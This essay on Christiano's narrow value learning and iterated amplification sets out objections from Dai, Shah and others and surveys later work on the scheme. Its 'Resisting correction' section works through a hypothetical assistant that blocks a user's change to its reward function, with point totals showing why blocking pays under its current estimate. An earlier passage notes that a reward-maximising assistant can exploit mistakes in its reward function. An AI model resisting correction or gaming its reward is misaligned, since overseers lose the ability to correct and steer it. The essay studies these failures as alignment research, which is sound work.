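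Some errors may not appear until a later round. *ALBA*, a critique of an earlier version of Christiano's scheme, argues that it makes no sense to call an agent "aligned" without regard to its capacity. It gives the example of a reward function that perfectly matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people can think of. A more capable agent could bring about other circumstances, where nothing guarantees that the reward function matches human happiness.

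### Is copying safe and optimising unsafe?

A commenter under Cotra's summary argued that IDA is safe if each new assistant imitates the team before it, but unsafe if it optimises a reward signal from the team. Imitation seems safe because each assistant copies what a team of humans would do. For example, suppose the first assistant is a rock, and each team consists of one human and two copies of the latest assistant. The next assistant then imitates one human, the one after that imitates three, and the nth after the rock imitates 2ⁿ − 1. But a strong optimiser given a reward signal may find actions that score well but that no human in the team would have taken.

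Narrow IRL learns from the team's actions, as imitation does, but plans using the reward function it has inferred. How far the objection applies depends on how hard the assistant optimises. An assistant that uses the reward function only to match what the team achieves, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, is close to an imitator. Its behaviour may still differ, as the docking rocket's did.

The objection applies much more strongly to an assistant that maximises the reward function. Such an assistant can't earn reward by misleading a human rater, at least while nobody is rating it, but it can still exploit any mistake in the function. Unfortunately, this is also the version that could do better than the team. Imitation isn't perfectly safe either, because real copies are imperfect and a scheme that uses thousands of them could accumulate their errors.

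### Staying in control and keeping options open

In the Arbital essay, Christiano conceded that the narrow approach might not be enough, because a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and eventually we will want to use them. But he thought that narrow learning would achieve more than it first appears to, and gave three reasons.

Some instrumental goals are both clear and far-reaching. People want to stay in control of the AI systems they use, to gain resources and influence, and to understand the world and their own wishes better. A system could learn these goals and use all its ability to pursue them without working out what people ultimately want. The resources it gained would then remain under human control.

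Assuming that people act roughly optimally is a poor way to learn how much they want to stay in control. Suppose someone approves 95% of an assistant's requests for new permissions, mostly without reading them. An observer that assumes β = 1 will infer that approving is about 2.9 points better than refusing, and therefore that the person cares little about control. Christiano expected such systems to keep gathering data and questioning their users. Asking people whether they want to stay in control would probably work better than counting their approvals, but the goal would then come from their answers rather than from the optimality assumption.

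Wei Dai doubted that a system could handle goals like gaining resources without knowing what the resources were for. It could fairly easily learn a list of useful resources and what each was worth in the circumstances it had seen, but the list would generalise badly. A general concept of resources would be more useful, but Dai questioned whether a system could work out what resources were worth in a new situation without at least a rough idea of their eventual use.

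This was also why Dai doubted that such a system could learn to keep options open. Someone who knows a person's ultimate goals can easily work out which options matter. Without that knowledge, Dai thought, learning which options matter would be like learning a big multiplication table as a series of unrelated facts. Shah replied that keeping options open is a good policy for anyone trying to help a person whose wishes are uncertain, but acknowledged that with a short enough time horizon, it could be better to bet on the most likely goal.

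For example, suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the person wants a free morning for their report and a 30% chance that they want it for a client visit. Preparing for the right one is worth 10, and preparing for the wrong one is worth nothing, so preparing for the report today is worth 7 on average. Waiting gives a reward of −1 today and 10 tomorrow, once the person has said which it is. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. An assistant that considers only today compares 7 with −1 and prepares for the report without waiting.

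Shah added that a narrow learner would probably have some idea of people's ultimate goals, such as staying alive and being happy rather than suffering. It would use this idea to interpret their immediate goals, but wouldn't try to maximise the ultimate ones. Dai compared this to a human assistant, who may know roughly what their boss wants from life without trying to maximise it directly. Shah mostly agreed, but described these ideas as speculation.

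This seems a reasonable answer to Dai, but it gives up some of the simplicity of the narrow approach, because the observer needs a rough, though not exact, theory of what people ultimately want. Current language models may already be good enough to supply one, since they can draw on broad expectations about people.

### Helping people think

Christiano's second defence is that a narrow learner could help people deliberate. Errors in someone's reasoning presumably work against their short-term aims, such as getting a sum right or considering every objection, so a system could correct them without understanding the person's deeper values. We could then define an outcome's value as the value the person would assign it after long deliberation with advisers and tools. This would leave much of the easy goal inference problem to the person's corrected reasoning.

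The assumption that people act roughly optimally is plausible when their mistakes are slips they would recognise if someone pointed them out. It is less plausible for someone who stops looking for objections as soon as they reach a conclusion they like. That person errs in the same direction every time, and an observer that assumes they reason well will infer that they wanted to stop there and might help them stop sooner.

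Dai raised a more basic objection, that human deliberation may be safe only because people are limited in what they can do. For example, someone might want to make themselves completely certain that God exists before thinking any further. Because they can't, they keep thinking, and eventually realise that such certainty would be a bad idea. Dai also quoted a member of the same online community who had once resolved to follow a particular principle of decision theory from then on, and was later glad that they had been unable to bind themselves to it. An assistant that is very good at achieving people's near-term goals could remove such limits.

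Shah's essay on human–AI interaction accepts part of this concern. Shah wrote that people don't fully know their own goals, so we can't always rely on them to give adequate feedback, and that we also have to manage the process by which they learn what they want. The essay's description of the problem doesn't solve it. A designer could forbid an assistant to help with irreversible changes to someone's beliefs, but that rule would come from the designer rather than from the person's actions.

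Commenters on Steven Byrnes's essay *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* had a similar exchange in 2026. One suggested that people who improve the world may do so partly because their intelligence is limited. AI developers couldn't rely on the same safeguard, because someone could copy a deliberately limited system and remove the limit. Another commenter replied that the important constraints might instead be having a body and growing up among others of similar ability.

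### Relying on better assistants

The third defence is bootstrapping, the idea behind IDA. If people can make and carry out very sophisticated plans with the help of assistants, it may be enough for each assistant to help with short-term goals. Christiano thought that users could not fall too far behind their AI systems, but would not have to match their speed. A user could spend days evaluating a decision that the system had made in seconds, or delegate the evaluation to people they trust.

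Better assistants could make the optimality assumption more accurate. Someone whose assistant warns them about scheduling clashes will make fewer bad bookings, so their actions will reveal more about their goals. But people will also use their assistants to attempt harder things. They might move from booking meetings to running a company, where Christiano doubted that a simple model of human error would be good enough. The assumption will therefore become more accurate over successive rounds only if people's decisions improve faster than their tasks become harder, and no experiment has tested whether this happens.

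Christiano predicted that effective narrow learning would make even superintelligent systems significantly easier to control, but admitted that "we don't understand the relationship very well".

### Resisting correction

A person's near-term goals change, so a narrow assistant that works for years must keep getting new information about them. The simplest design keeps updating its estimate of the reward function and always acts on the latest one. Shah pointed out that such a system has a reason to stop the updates, because by its current estimate, any change to the reward function will make its future actions worse.

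Suppose the assistant currently believes that protecting a morning is worth 1 point and protecting an afternoon is worth nothing. It expects that after three days the person will tell it to protect afternoons instead. Blocking this correction subtracts 1 point. Over ten days, accepting the correction earns 3 points and blocking it earns 9.

A short planning horizon doesn't reliably stop an assistant from blocking a correction. On the first day, an assistant that plans three days ahead has no reason to block the correction, because it expects the full reward on all three days without doing so. But if it replans every day, then by the third day its plan includes two days after the correction, and blocking brings a total reward of 2, compared with 1 for accepting.

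A commenter on Shah's essay suggested telling the system that people's disapproval of tampering outweighs anything it could gain. The commenter also suggested increasing the reward as the system becomes more certain of the person's goals, which would give it a reason to keep learning. Shah considered the first idea promising and agreed that uncertainty about the reward could help.

The optimality assumption can help here, because an assistant that assumes people choose roughly well should treat a correction as evidence that afternoons have become the better choice. Suppose it thinks the person will switch only if protecting afternoons is by then worth 1 a day and protecting mornings is worth nothing. Accepting the correction then brings 10 over ten days, and blocking it brings 2. But the assistant has to plan with this in mind from the start. If it treats the correction as only a change to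 its reward, it will still try to prevent the correction. An assistant that has learned to regard many of the person's choices as mistakes may also dismiss the correction as another mistake.

### What became of the scheme

The first published experiments didn't use narrow IRL. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained a neural network on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph. A hand-written program, rather than a person, broke each question into easier ones. The neural network answered those, then learned to predict the combined answers through supervised learning.

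It learned almost as quickly as a network trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to break up a question, whereas direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. This showed that the training process could work without an external measure of success. But the experiments couldn't show whether people can break up real tasks this way, or what happens when they make systematic mistakes.

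Christiano and his co-authors presented IRL as an alternative to their method. They argued that using IRL for tasks beyond human ability requires a model of human thought accurate enough to predict what people would prefer without their mental limitations. Such a model would be extremely complex, and no data could show that it was correct. This is mainly a criticism of broad IRL, since narrow IRL doesn't use such a model. They did expect that many important applications would involve learning a reward function from the amplified system and then maximising it, but they left that to future work.

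In 2025 the company Deep Cogito released language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, trained with a method it called IDA. In its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), amplification means letting a model use more computation to reach a better answer, and distillation means training the model to produce such answers directly. The company reported that its models beat the best open models of the same size on most standard benchmarks. It doesn't mention a person directing the amplification or a step that infers goals from actions, so the results provide little evidence about the safety argument that Cotra described. No published version of IDA appears to have used narrow IRL.

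*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites the original idea as one way to produce training signals for hard questions, but studies how a person can check a single model's answer. Byrnes considers IDA a dead end because he doesn't think its algorithms would be powerful enough, though he still sees promise in systems that act on human approval.

Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, now has a different agenda. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to estimate from a model's internal structure how often it would fail catastrophically, then train the model to reduce that estimate. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the introduction to an interview from November, Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.
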